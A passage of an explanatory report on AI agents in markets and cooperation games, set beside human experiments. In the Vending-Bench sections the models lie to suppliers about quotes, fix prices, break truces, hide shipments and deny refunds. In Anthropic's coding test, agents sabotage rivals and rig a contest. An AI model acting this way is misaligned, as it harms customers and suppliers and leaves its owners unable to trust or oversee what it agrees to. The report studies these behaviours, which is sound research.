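| Market | Chance that the next customer knows (q) | Chance of another customer (δ) needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers** | 0 | No value is high enough |
| **Strangers with patchy feedback** | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| **Strangers with good feedback** | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| **Lasting partners** | 1 | 0.50 |

When partners deal with each other repeatedly, a seller's next customer is the one it cheated, so q is 1. In a market of strangers, feedback moves q closer to 1, depending on how many buyers write reports and how many read them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes current agents as roughly like strangers without feedback, since they "enter the market with no reputation to lose".

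### The first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. The businesses were mostly the kind that people still phone, such as restaurants and building contractors, because their websites may not list every option. Two agents can discuss the options with almost no effort, so they may find deals that a person would have missed.

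All the customers and businesses are synthetic. A customer might want empanadas, agua fresca and free parking. The customer's agent does not know which restaurants offer these or at what price, and the restaurants' agents do not know the customer's budget. The agents can search for businesses, send messages, fetch new messages, propose an order and pay. A central server runs the search and processes the payments.

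Bansal and colleagues measured welfare, the economists' term for how much participants benefit overall. The best models came close to the highest possible welfare when search worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over sellers with better offers.

An agent that is ten times as likely to accept the first of two proposals as the second accepts the first 91% of the time. At thirty times, the figure is 97%. If one proposal is worth 2 points to the customer and the other 1, and each is equally likely to arrive first, the customer gains 1.5 points on average, the same as from choosing by coin toss. If the worse proposal always arrives first, the average falls to about 1.1 points at the tenfold ratio.

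The bias toward first offers also weakens the protection that comes from choosing partners, because an agent that takes the first offer pays little attention to who made it. A seller that checks its stock before promising anything would also lose business to one that promises at once. A marketplace could hold all proposals until a deadline and then show them together, so that sellers would gain nothing by hurrying. A customer's agent might still favour whichever proposal it reads first, so the marketplace would have to show them in random order.

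Bansal and colleagues also tested whether agents could be talked into bad choices, and report biases and vulnerabilities across the models. Their experiments provide less evidence about honesty after the sale, because none of the five actions involves delivering anything. A customer's agent also cannot leave a review or ask for a refund, although researchers can add both to the software. The models date from 2025, so current agents may choose more carefully.

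### Bargaining on behalf of colleagues

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees for one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's messaging program without going back to the employees for approval.

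The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but the employees were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. The employees exchanged goods based on the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, but they learned which market counted only after completing a survey about all four.

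| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| **Deals completed** | About 2 more per person |
| **Price received for the same item** | $2.68 more |
| **Price paid for the same item** | $2.45 less |
| **Chance that an item sells** | 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |

The median price was $12, so these differences matter. In one case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The buyer paid the extra $27, because bargaining over a price only divides the gain from a trade. A better bargainer increases the total gain only by completing trades that would otherwise have failed. Opus may have done some of this, though some of its extra deals may have replaced deals that other agents would have made.

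The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three, but a larger survey might find that people do notice. But the survey showed the employees all four results, while a customer in an ordinary market sees only one.

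An owner's instructions to an agent mattered much less than the model it ran on. Some employees asked for friendly negotiation, and others told their agents to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, aggression had no significant effect on sale prices or on the chance of a sale.

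This looks very different from the experiments of Pal and colleagues, where a single sentence in the prompt could make a cooperative model defect. One likely reason is that an agent in the prisoner's dilemma can defect without its partner's consent, whereas a buyer that insists on a very low price needs the seller to accept it, and the seller can wait for another buyer. The evidence on instructions is also weaker than the evidence on models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random, while the employees chose their own instructions.

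Project Deal gave the agents hardly any opportunity to cheat. They only made agreements. The employees then met to hand over the goods, and Anthropic settled the money afterwards through gift cards. No agent could take a payment and keep the item, and an employee who refused to hand one over would have had to answer to a colleague. The owners were lasting partners in the sense used for the three laboratory markets, even though their agents had never met. An agent could still have misdescribed an item. Anthropic did find one agent inventing details about its life, including a move to a new home, but it was arranging a free day out with a dog and had nothing to gain from the invention.

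### A price agreement that lasted less than a day

Rival sellers have more reason to break their word. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It buys stock from suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and is scored on its final account balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send payments, but each tries to make the most money for itself.

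According to Inc. Russia, the models knew that their rivals were AIs, but each had a human name that hid which model it was. The models could complain to a simulated management, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

In the solo version, Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182, which GPT-6 Astra has since raised to $15,515. In the July 2026 round of Arena, the competitive version, TechFeed reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had about $3,200.

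In that round, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol lowered its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the management and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

Suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them, everyone buys from the cheapest machine, and machines with the same price share the customers equally. Their daily profits are:

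| | Seller that cuts its price | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **All charge $2.15** | – | $6.50 |
| **One charges $2.14** | $19.20 | $0 |
| **All charge $2.14** | – | $6.40 |
| **All charge $1.50** | – | $0 |

A seller that undercuts its rivals by a cent gains $12.70 on the first day. If the rivals then match its price, it earns 10 cents a day less than before, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained. If they cut their prices to $1.50 instead, it would take only two. Matching the price, as Opus did, is therefore a very weak punishment. It also leaves every seller just as tempted to undercut again, now from $2.14.

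TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, across all runs, Andon Labs counted 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts do not establish which model was most likely to break a truce, because a model that joins more truces has more to break. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

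Some of Opus 5's conduct looks like opportunism in the sense used here. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 agreed on minimum prices with its rivals while planning to undercut them on the most profitable products. That is more deliberate than abandoning an agreement after someone else has broken it.

### A cartel is cooperation at the customers' expense

A cartel is an agreement between sellers not to compete, for example by keeping prices up or dividing the market. The three vending machine sellers face a social dilemma, in which a seller cooperates by keeping to the $2.15 price, and Sol defected.

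These labels reflect only the sellers' interests. Suppose that besides the 30 customers who would buy water at $2.15, six others would pay at most $1.80. If competition brought the price down to $1.50, all 36 would buy. At $2.15, the six go without, and each loses the 30 cents they would have gained, or $1.80 in total. The other 30 each pay 65 cents more, or $19.50 in total. The cartel therefore costs customers $21.30 a day, while the sellers gain only $19.50. Sol cheated its rivals when it broke the agreement, but it also saved customers a cent a bottle.

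Anything that helps agents cooperate can therefore also help a cartel last. Rivals that expect to meet every day for a year can threaten a price war. In the example, a seller that expects retaliation to push the price down to $1.50 should keep the agreement if the chance of another day of trading is above about 0.66. Opus 5 offered to supply its rivals at a discount if they kept their retail prices at a level that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. A reputation for keeping agreements would make a seller a more attractive cartel partner, and an enforceable contract would remove any incentive to undercut.

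Competition law exists partly to prevent this kind of cooperation. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved toward similar arrangements.

A single rate of cooperation is a poor measure of an agent in a market, because customers want sellers to keep their promises to buyers but not to agree with one another on prices. To test for this, an evaluator would have to count customers' gains and losses as well as sellers' profits. Counting every player's earnings, as Leibo and colleagues proposed for unfamiliar bots in Melting Pot, would not be enough, because the customers in a pricing game are usually simulated by its rules and are not players.

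### Colluding with rivals and lying to suppliers

Andon Labs has tested successive models in the same setting, and the results do not follow a steady trend. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports finding no instance of the deception or power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than those models, and it earned less money.

GPT-5.5 also did well without deception. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in this comparison, but Andon Labs says the earlier GPT models also scored well without misconduct, and it found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited were real.

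Deception returned a few weeks after Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 started price collusion. It also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

The table sets these findings beside those for Opus 5 and the three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026.

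| | Price collusion with rivals | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | Did not start any against Fable 5 | None reported |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Yes, less than earlier models | None found |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Yes, and started it | Yes |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Yes, in all six games | Yes |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | No, rejected it about thirty times | Yes |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | No | Yes |
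| **Grok 4.7** | No | Yes |

Opus 4.8 colluded but did not lie to suppliers, whereas the three newest models lied to suppliers but did not collude. A developer that trains a model to refuse price-fixing therefore cannot assume that the model will also be honest in a negotiation. The absence of cartels in September is better evidence that Opus 5.5 is unwilling to collude than that GPT-6 Sol or Grok 4.7 is. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it, while the other two may just have lacked a willing partner. There were only four Arena games, all with the same three models.

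Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was still in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused its request to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price, which saved it 35 cents a can.

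In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real purchase prices by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied about quotes, which Andon Labs had not seen a GPT model do before, and it kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 lied to rivals as well as suppliers. It also left a reminder in its notes to keep hiding duplicate shipments.

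Most of this is cheating of a kind that Project Deal could not test, because an agent that keeps goods it has not paid for breaks its side of a deal. Customers also had trouble getting refunds. Opus 5.5 refused them and Grok 4.7 refused most of them, while Opus 5, according to TechRepublic, paid out only $8.54 in refunds in its six Arena games. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied directly to customers but ignored requests from people who were owed money.

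GPT-6 Astra, which never lied in Andon Labs' tests, has the highest solo average, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second with $14,428. Opus 5.5 also lied and made $9,235, less than Opus 5. Lying is clearly not necessary for a high score, but these models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much any of them gained from lying. A better experiment would run the same model with and without an instruction never to make up a quote.

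All of these cases come from a simulation, and Andon Labs accepts that the models knew this. It also treats the evidence as a set of observations, too limited to rank the models confidently by how far each can be trusted. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson does not think the simulation is a reason to dismiss the results, because people can usually tell a game from real life and nobody has yet shown that models can.

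### Agents that make the same choice

The Arena models negotiated their cartels by email. Anthropic's August 2026 study tested whether agents need to talk to each other to collude. It put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the cent by watching a public list.

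A public price list can be enough to discourage undercutting, partly because agents react quickly. In the vending-machine example, undercutting gains $12.70 because the rivals take a whole day to react. If the machines sell evenly over 12 hours and the rivals match the new price within one hour, the gain falls to about $1.06, and the later loss of 10 cents a day cancels it in 11 days instead of 127. Agents can check prices every few seconds, so a seller may see little point in cutting its price. Buyers normally benefit from a public price list, but in this case it also lets sellers see as soon as one of them starts to compete.

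The agents were also very similar. Anthropic describes them as "low variance" because agents that run on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a new branch of their code. Two sellers this alike can arrive at the same price without any agreement, since each sets the price the other would have set.

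Similarity had the opposite effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could talk. They all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. This complicates the argument that similar agents have a reason to cooperate, because these agents seem to have made the same choice without expecting the others to make it.

In a market, such uniformity could lead many agents to make the same small error. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all tried to get their own jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and many will run on other developers' models.

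### Telling who is lying

A supplier could protect itself from a fake quote by checking it against other information. Anthropic tested a similar skill by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable.

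The newer models were better at this. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A supplier in Vending-Bench is in a harder position because only the buyer knows what it pays elsewhere. Without a second report to compare, even a careful supplier cannot detect a lie from the price the buyer quotes. It can ask for an invoice, or offer the price it would accept regardless of what the buyer claims.

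More suspicion does not always help. In a separate test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also held a fact of its own that the group needed to find the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that distrusts every unconfirmed report would do badly on this test, because each decisive fact comes from only one agent.

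### Agreements that cost an agent's owner

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. Only one version could run, so their owners' goals were incompatible. None of the agents knew about the others at first, but they soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another, locking rivals out of their accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down the rivals' work.

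Some groups then worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised and agreed on a truce. With Mythos 5 agents, 98% of 120 runs ended this way. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Even so, the more capable models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version ran fastest. The agent writing in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The two losing agents accepted the result and gave up the task their owners had set. This avoided a destructive fight, and an owner would often approve. But an owner who sends an agent to bargain over a price wants it to make some concessions and refuse others, and may never learn which ones it made.

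## How closely do populations of agents resemble human ones?

Many of the experiments described so far put agents into games that economists first designed for people, so researchers can compare how agents and people play. The comparison matters to anyone who will have to deal with agents, and to social scientists, some of whom now use language models as substitutes for human participants.

### What people do with strangers

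In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) had students play a game with the same payoffs as the dataset swap, at 10 cents a point. Groups of 14 played repeated games, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. In some sessions, partners stayed together for a whole game. In others, the software drew new pairs every round and nobody could recognise anyone. Duffy and Ochs calculated that the threat of spreading defection, as in Kandori's theory, could sustain full cooperation among these strangers, even in groups of 30.

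Fixed partners cooperated 55% of the time and strangers 7.5%. The gap grew with experience. In the first round, the rates were 48% and 43%, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second half of the sessions, they were 63% and 4.5%. Groups of six strangers did not cooperate significantly more than groups of 14. When a group switched from fixed partners to strangers, cooperation collapsed at once, so people who had learned to cooperate with one partner did not carry the habit over to strangers.

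Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found far more cooperation, at 59.5%, among players who also met at random, could not recognise one another and saw only their own encounters. The rate rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. But the conditions were more favourable. Each group had only four members, another round followed with probability 0.95, and cooperating cost 5 points while giving the partner 20, so b was four times c instead of twice. With these payoffs, the earlier calculation for four agents gives a threshold of 0.44 for δ, compared with 0.69 in the dataset swap. When Camera and Casari enlarged the groups to 14, cooperation fell to 24%.

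In the groups of four, showing players a list of everyone's past moves without names made no difference to cooperation (58.6%), but adding names raised it to 81.5%. Letting players fine a partner raised it to 74%, though the fines used up much of the gain.

Names can support both direct and indirect reciprocity. The players strongly tended to defect against those who had cheated them, and tended to disregard how a partner had treated others. Names probably helped mainly by letting people recognise who had cheated them, which is useful in a group of four, where the same two people meet every three rounds on average. In the groups of 14 that Duffy and Ochs studied, cooperation stayed below 20% even when players saw a new partner's last move. But people do pay some attention to records. In an experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, which Duffy and Ochs describe, people were much more willing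 to make a costly gift to a stranger if later partners would see a score based on the giver's past conduct.

The students' results can be compared with those of the language models in CoopEval because the payoffs match. The first row for people comes from separate sessions in which 42 students first played a single round.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **One round** | 26% | 10% |
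| **Same partner throughout** | 55% | 77% |
| **New partner each round, recent conduct visible** | Under 20% | 41% |

Both the agents and the students cooperated far more with a lasting partner than with a series of strangers. Their levels of cooperation are harder to compare because the students saw one past move instead of three, expected ten rounds instead of five and played many games in a row.

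In the sessions that began with a single round, Duffy and Ochs also asked each student how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before he or she would. Between 50% and 79% of each group named a number, with a median of eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. Most students were therefore conditional cooperators, whose choice depends on what they expect others to do. If they come to expect only five cooperators, those who need eight will stop cooperating, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling.

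Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the usual decline of contributions in public goods games to a similar habit. Many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each gives about 3.9 each by the tenth round, even though no one set out to free ride completely.

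How people treat one another also varies between societies. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports three behavioural experiments in 15 populations. People behaved more fairly where they bought a larger share of their calories, a measure of involvement in markets, and they punished more in larger communities. Richard McElreath, one of the researchers, explains in Science 2.0 that people in a small town can rely on reputation, while New York needs something that works without it, such as punishment. These findings are correlations, and fair dealing may help markets grow as much as markets encourage fair dealing. Still, a model that behaves like students in one city may match people elsewhere poorly.

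### Matching the average and matching the individuals

Suppose two populations each cooperate 40% of the time. In the first, 40% of the members always cooperate and the others never do. In the second, every member cooperates at random with probability 0.4. A public record of past moves would be useful in the first population, because cooperators could use it to find one another, but not in the second, where a member's past moves don't help predict their next one. A researcher who wants to know how a reputation system would affect a human population therefore needs agents that match how individuals decide, as well as how often they cooperate overall.

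Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with a language model agent in place of each participant. They used two networks. One was a regular grid of 625 players with about four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In each round, a player chose one move for all its neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and every other result gave a player nothing. The agents saw their neighbours' last moves and earnings. The researchers called the moves green and brown in the prompt to make the game harder to recognise.

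The researchers first tried nine open models on the grid and got very different levels of cooperation. They continued with Llama 4 because its average came closest to the human one. Its match on the grid is therefore weaker evidence, since one of nine models may come close by luck. The uneven network and the versions in which players got new neighbours every round are fairer tests. The table gives the average rate of cooperation and the standard deviation of individuals' rates (in percentage points), which measures how much individuals differed.

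| | People: average | Agents: average | People: spread | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid, fixed neighbours** | 37% | 29% | 17 | 7 |
| **Uneven network, fixed neighbours** | 41% | 31% | 16 | 15 |
| **Grid, new neighbours each round** | 29% | 24% | 21 | 5 |
| **Uneven network, new neighbours each round** | 32% | 36% | 21 | 9 |

As in the human experiment, cooperation among the agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference when neighbours were fixed. The average levels of cooperation matched less closely. When neighbours kept changing, people cooperated less on both networks, whereas the agents cooperated less on the grid but more on the uneven network.

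In three of the four conditions, the agents were much more alike than the people were. Varying the randomness of the agents' output or giving them different personas did not change this, and Qwen3, another open model, also produced too little variety. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared the agents with imaginary players who all cooperate at random at the average human rate. They measured the mismatch with people as the average amount by which individual cooperation rates would have to shift for the two distributions to match. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, this was 7.4 percentage points for the random players and 9.1 for Llama. With changing neighbours, Llama did worse than the random players on the grid but better on the uneven network. The random players had the advantage of starting from the human average, but they do not otherwise model human behaviour.

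The individual decisions differed even more. In the human experiment, people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so. This relationship was roughly linear and depended on whether they had cooperated themselves. The agents' responses were often steeper and did not follow a straight line. On the grid with fixed neighbours, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. An agent that exploits its neighbours would behave this way, since a defector earns the most when all its neighbours cooperate. Twenty repeated runs gave much the same curves.

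Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that acted at random brought some results closer to the human ones, perhaps because some humans had also played without a clear strategy. But the agents still followed different decision rules from the humans. A city that used such a simulation to plan a campaign could be badly misled, because persuading some residents to cooperate might make their real neighbours more likely to cooperate but simulated ones less likely.

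Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, report a similar pattern in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. Language models used human rules of thumb, such as changing their move after a bad result and cooperating more when they might meet a partner again. But they applied these rules more rigidly and responded less to changes in the game than people did.

### Contributions that hardly depend on the risk

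In a second comparison, agents differed from people even in their totals. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a collective-risk dilemma, a game developed to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, all six lose it with probability p.

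An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk, which is 36 at a 10% risk and 4 at a 90% risk. The two options are equal at a 50% risk, so a group that cares only about its average earnings should contribute nothing below that level and just reach the target above it. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half the games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

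Huynh and colleagues tested five models of a kind that a firm might run in large numbers, grouping each model with copies of itself. The table gives the average contribution per agent, out of 40. The three right-hand columns show the results when agents were told in the prompt that only their own final payoff mattered to them.

| | No risk | 10% and 90% risk combined | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
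|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, four models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and Grok contributed nearly everything it had. Four of the models also contributed when there was no risk, so their contributions protected nobody. A strong fear of losing everything cannot explain this, though it might make contributing 20 units reasonable even at a 10% risk.

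Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed almost the same amount in the game whatever the risk, even though they mostly identified, in separate questions, which strategy would earn more at a given risk. When the prompt said that only the agent's own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk but still gave an equal share at 10%, while only GPT moved from a small contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

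The researchers also placed each model with five scripted partners that never contributed, so the target was out of reach. An agent could sensibly contribute for a few rounds to find out what its partners would do. Once success became impossible, Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed almost nothing more, but Qwen contributed another 12 units on average and Grok another 11.

At a 90% risk, groups of Gemini agents look more cooperative than human groups because they always reached the target. But a simulation made up entirely of Gemini agents would not have shown how fragile this success was. When one Qwen agent replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and exact equal shares left no margin to cover the shortfall.

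### When people deal with machines

In a mixed population, people's expectations of machines also affect how much they cooperate. Experiments have repeatedly found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether language models could remove it. They had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Before choosing, the two partners sent each other two messages each. Some participants played with other people, and the rest played with agents running on GPT-4, which had one of three personas:

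- The cooperative agent tried to help its human partner.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own interest.
- The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest and gave its own slightly more weight.

Participants cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents, but also less with cooperative agents, which consistently kept their promises. When asked what others would do, participants who had met cooperative agents were divided between expecting people to return the agents' cooperation and expecting them to exploit it. The main results were the same whether the researchers had told participants that their partners were machines or only that they might be.

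Rates of cooperation were similar, but conduct differed. Participants agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with human partners, but they generally broke more of their promises to agents than to people. Fair agents sometimes broke promises too. Across the three personas, people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this shows a human-like readiness to stop cooperating with partners who do not reciprocate. But the personas also negotiated differently, so the comparison cannot establish that breaking promises made people more cooperative. Testing that would require agents that differ only in how often they break promises.

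No participant met the same partner twice, but those who played with agents met only one kind. After a few rounds, they could have formed an opinion of the agents in general, so they may have judged each new agent by the ones before it. In a market with many dishonest agents, people could distrust an honest newcomer for the same reason. Participants' estimates of how many others would cooperate also predicted their own cooperation better than their opinions of their partners did, as one would expect of conditional cooperators.

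People sometimes expect language models to cooperate. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used a number-guessing game like the one described earlier, in which the best guess is a fraction of the average. Participants chose zero, the equilibrium, more often against language models than against people. Of 11 who did so, six mentioned the models' ability to reason, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that all the winners could share the prize.

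### Why agents diverge, and what follows for stand-ins

A language model's training text contains many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and how people play it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues renamed the moves for this reason, but a model may still recognise the payoffs. An agent that reproduces a published result could therefore be repeating what it learned about the experiment, which would be little evidence that it can predict a new one. A better test is to run the agents first, record their results, and then run a new experiment with people. Training may also have taught models that an equal split is the normal answer. When Huynh and colleagues removed two hints about equal shares from the prompt, Gemini still contributed exactly one sixth of the target.

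Agents and people can also behave differently because their instructions differ. Duffy and Ochs told students that more points meant more money, and let them decide how much to care about their partners. CoopEval told its models to maximise their own points. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were more cooperative than people, so this instruction may explain much of why the rate in CoopEval's single-round dataset swap was only 10%, against 26% for students. Researchers who want agents to stand in for people should give both the same instructions and report how much the results change with the wording. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the prompt until the agents' average matched the human one, and would learn nothing about people from the match.

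Copies of one model also lack the differences found between people, which affects how a group responds to a shock. Suppose a group consists of 14 copies, each of which cooperates as long as it expects at least eight of the others to. If their expectation drops from eight to seven, all 14 stop at once. If their thresholds were instead spread evenly from 1 to 13, only about one member would stop at first. A simulation with copies can therefore show a sudden collapse where people would change gradually, and running more copies does not fix this. Mixing models from several developers adds variety, but those models may not differ in the ways people do.

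Finally, agents in these experiments have nothing real to lose. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues earned between 31 and 111 yuan, depending partly on their choices, whereas an agent's points are only numbers in its prompt. This could be one reason most models in the collective-risk game gave the same amount at a 10% risk as at 90%, although training could also explain it and the experiment can't separate the two. Agents like these would poorly predict how people respond to a larger fine or a more serious threat.

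Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues still see a use for agents that researchers have checked against human data, for instance to explore conditions that would be difficult to test with people. But a model that matches people in one setting may not match them in another, and researchers would have no human results from those conditions to reveal the mismatch.
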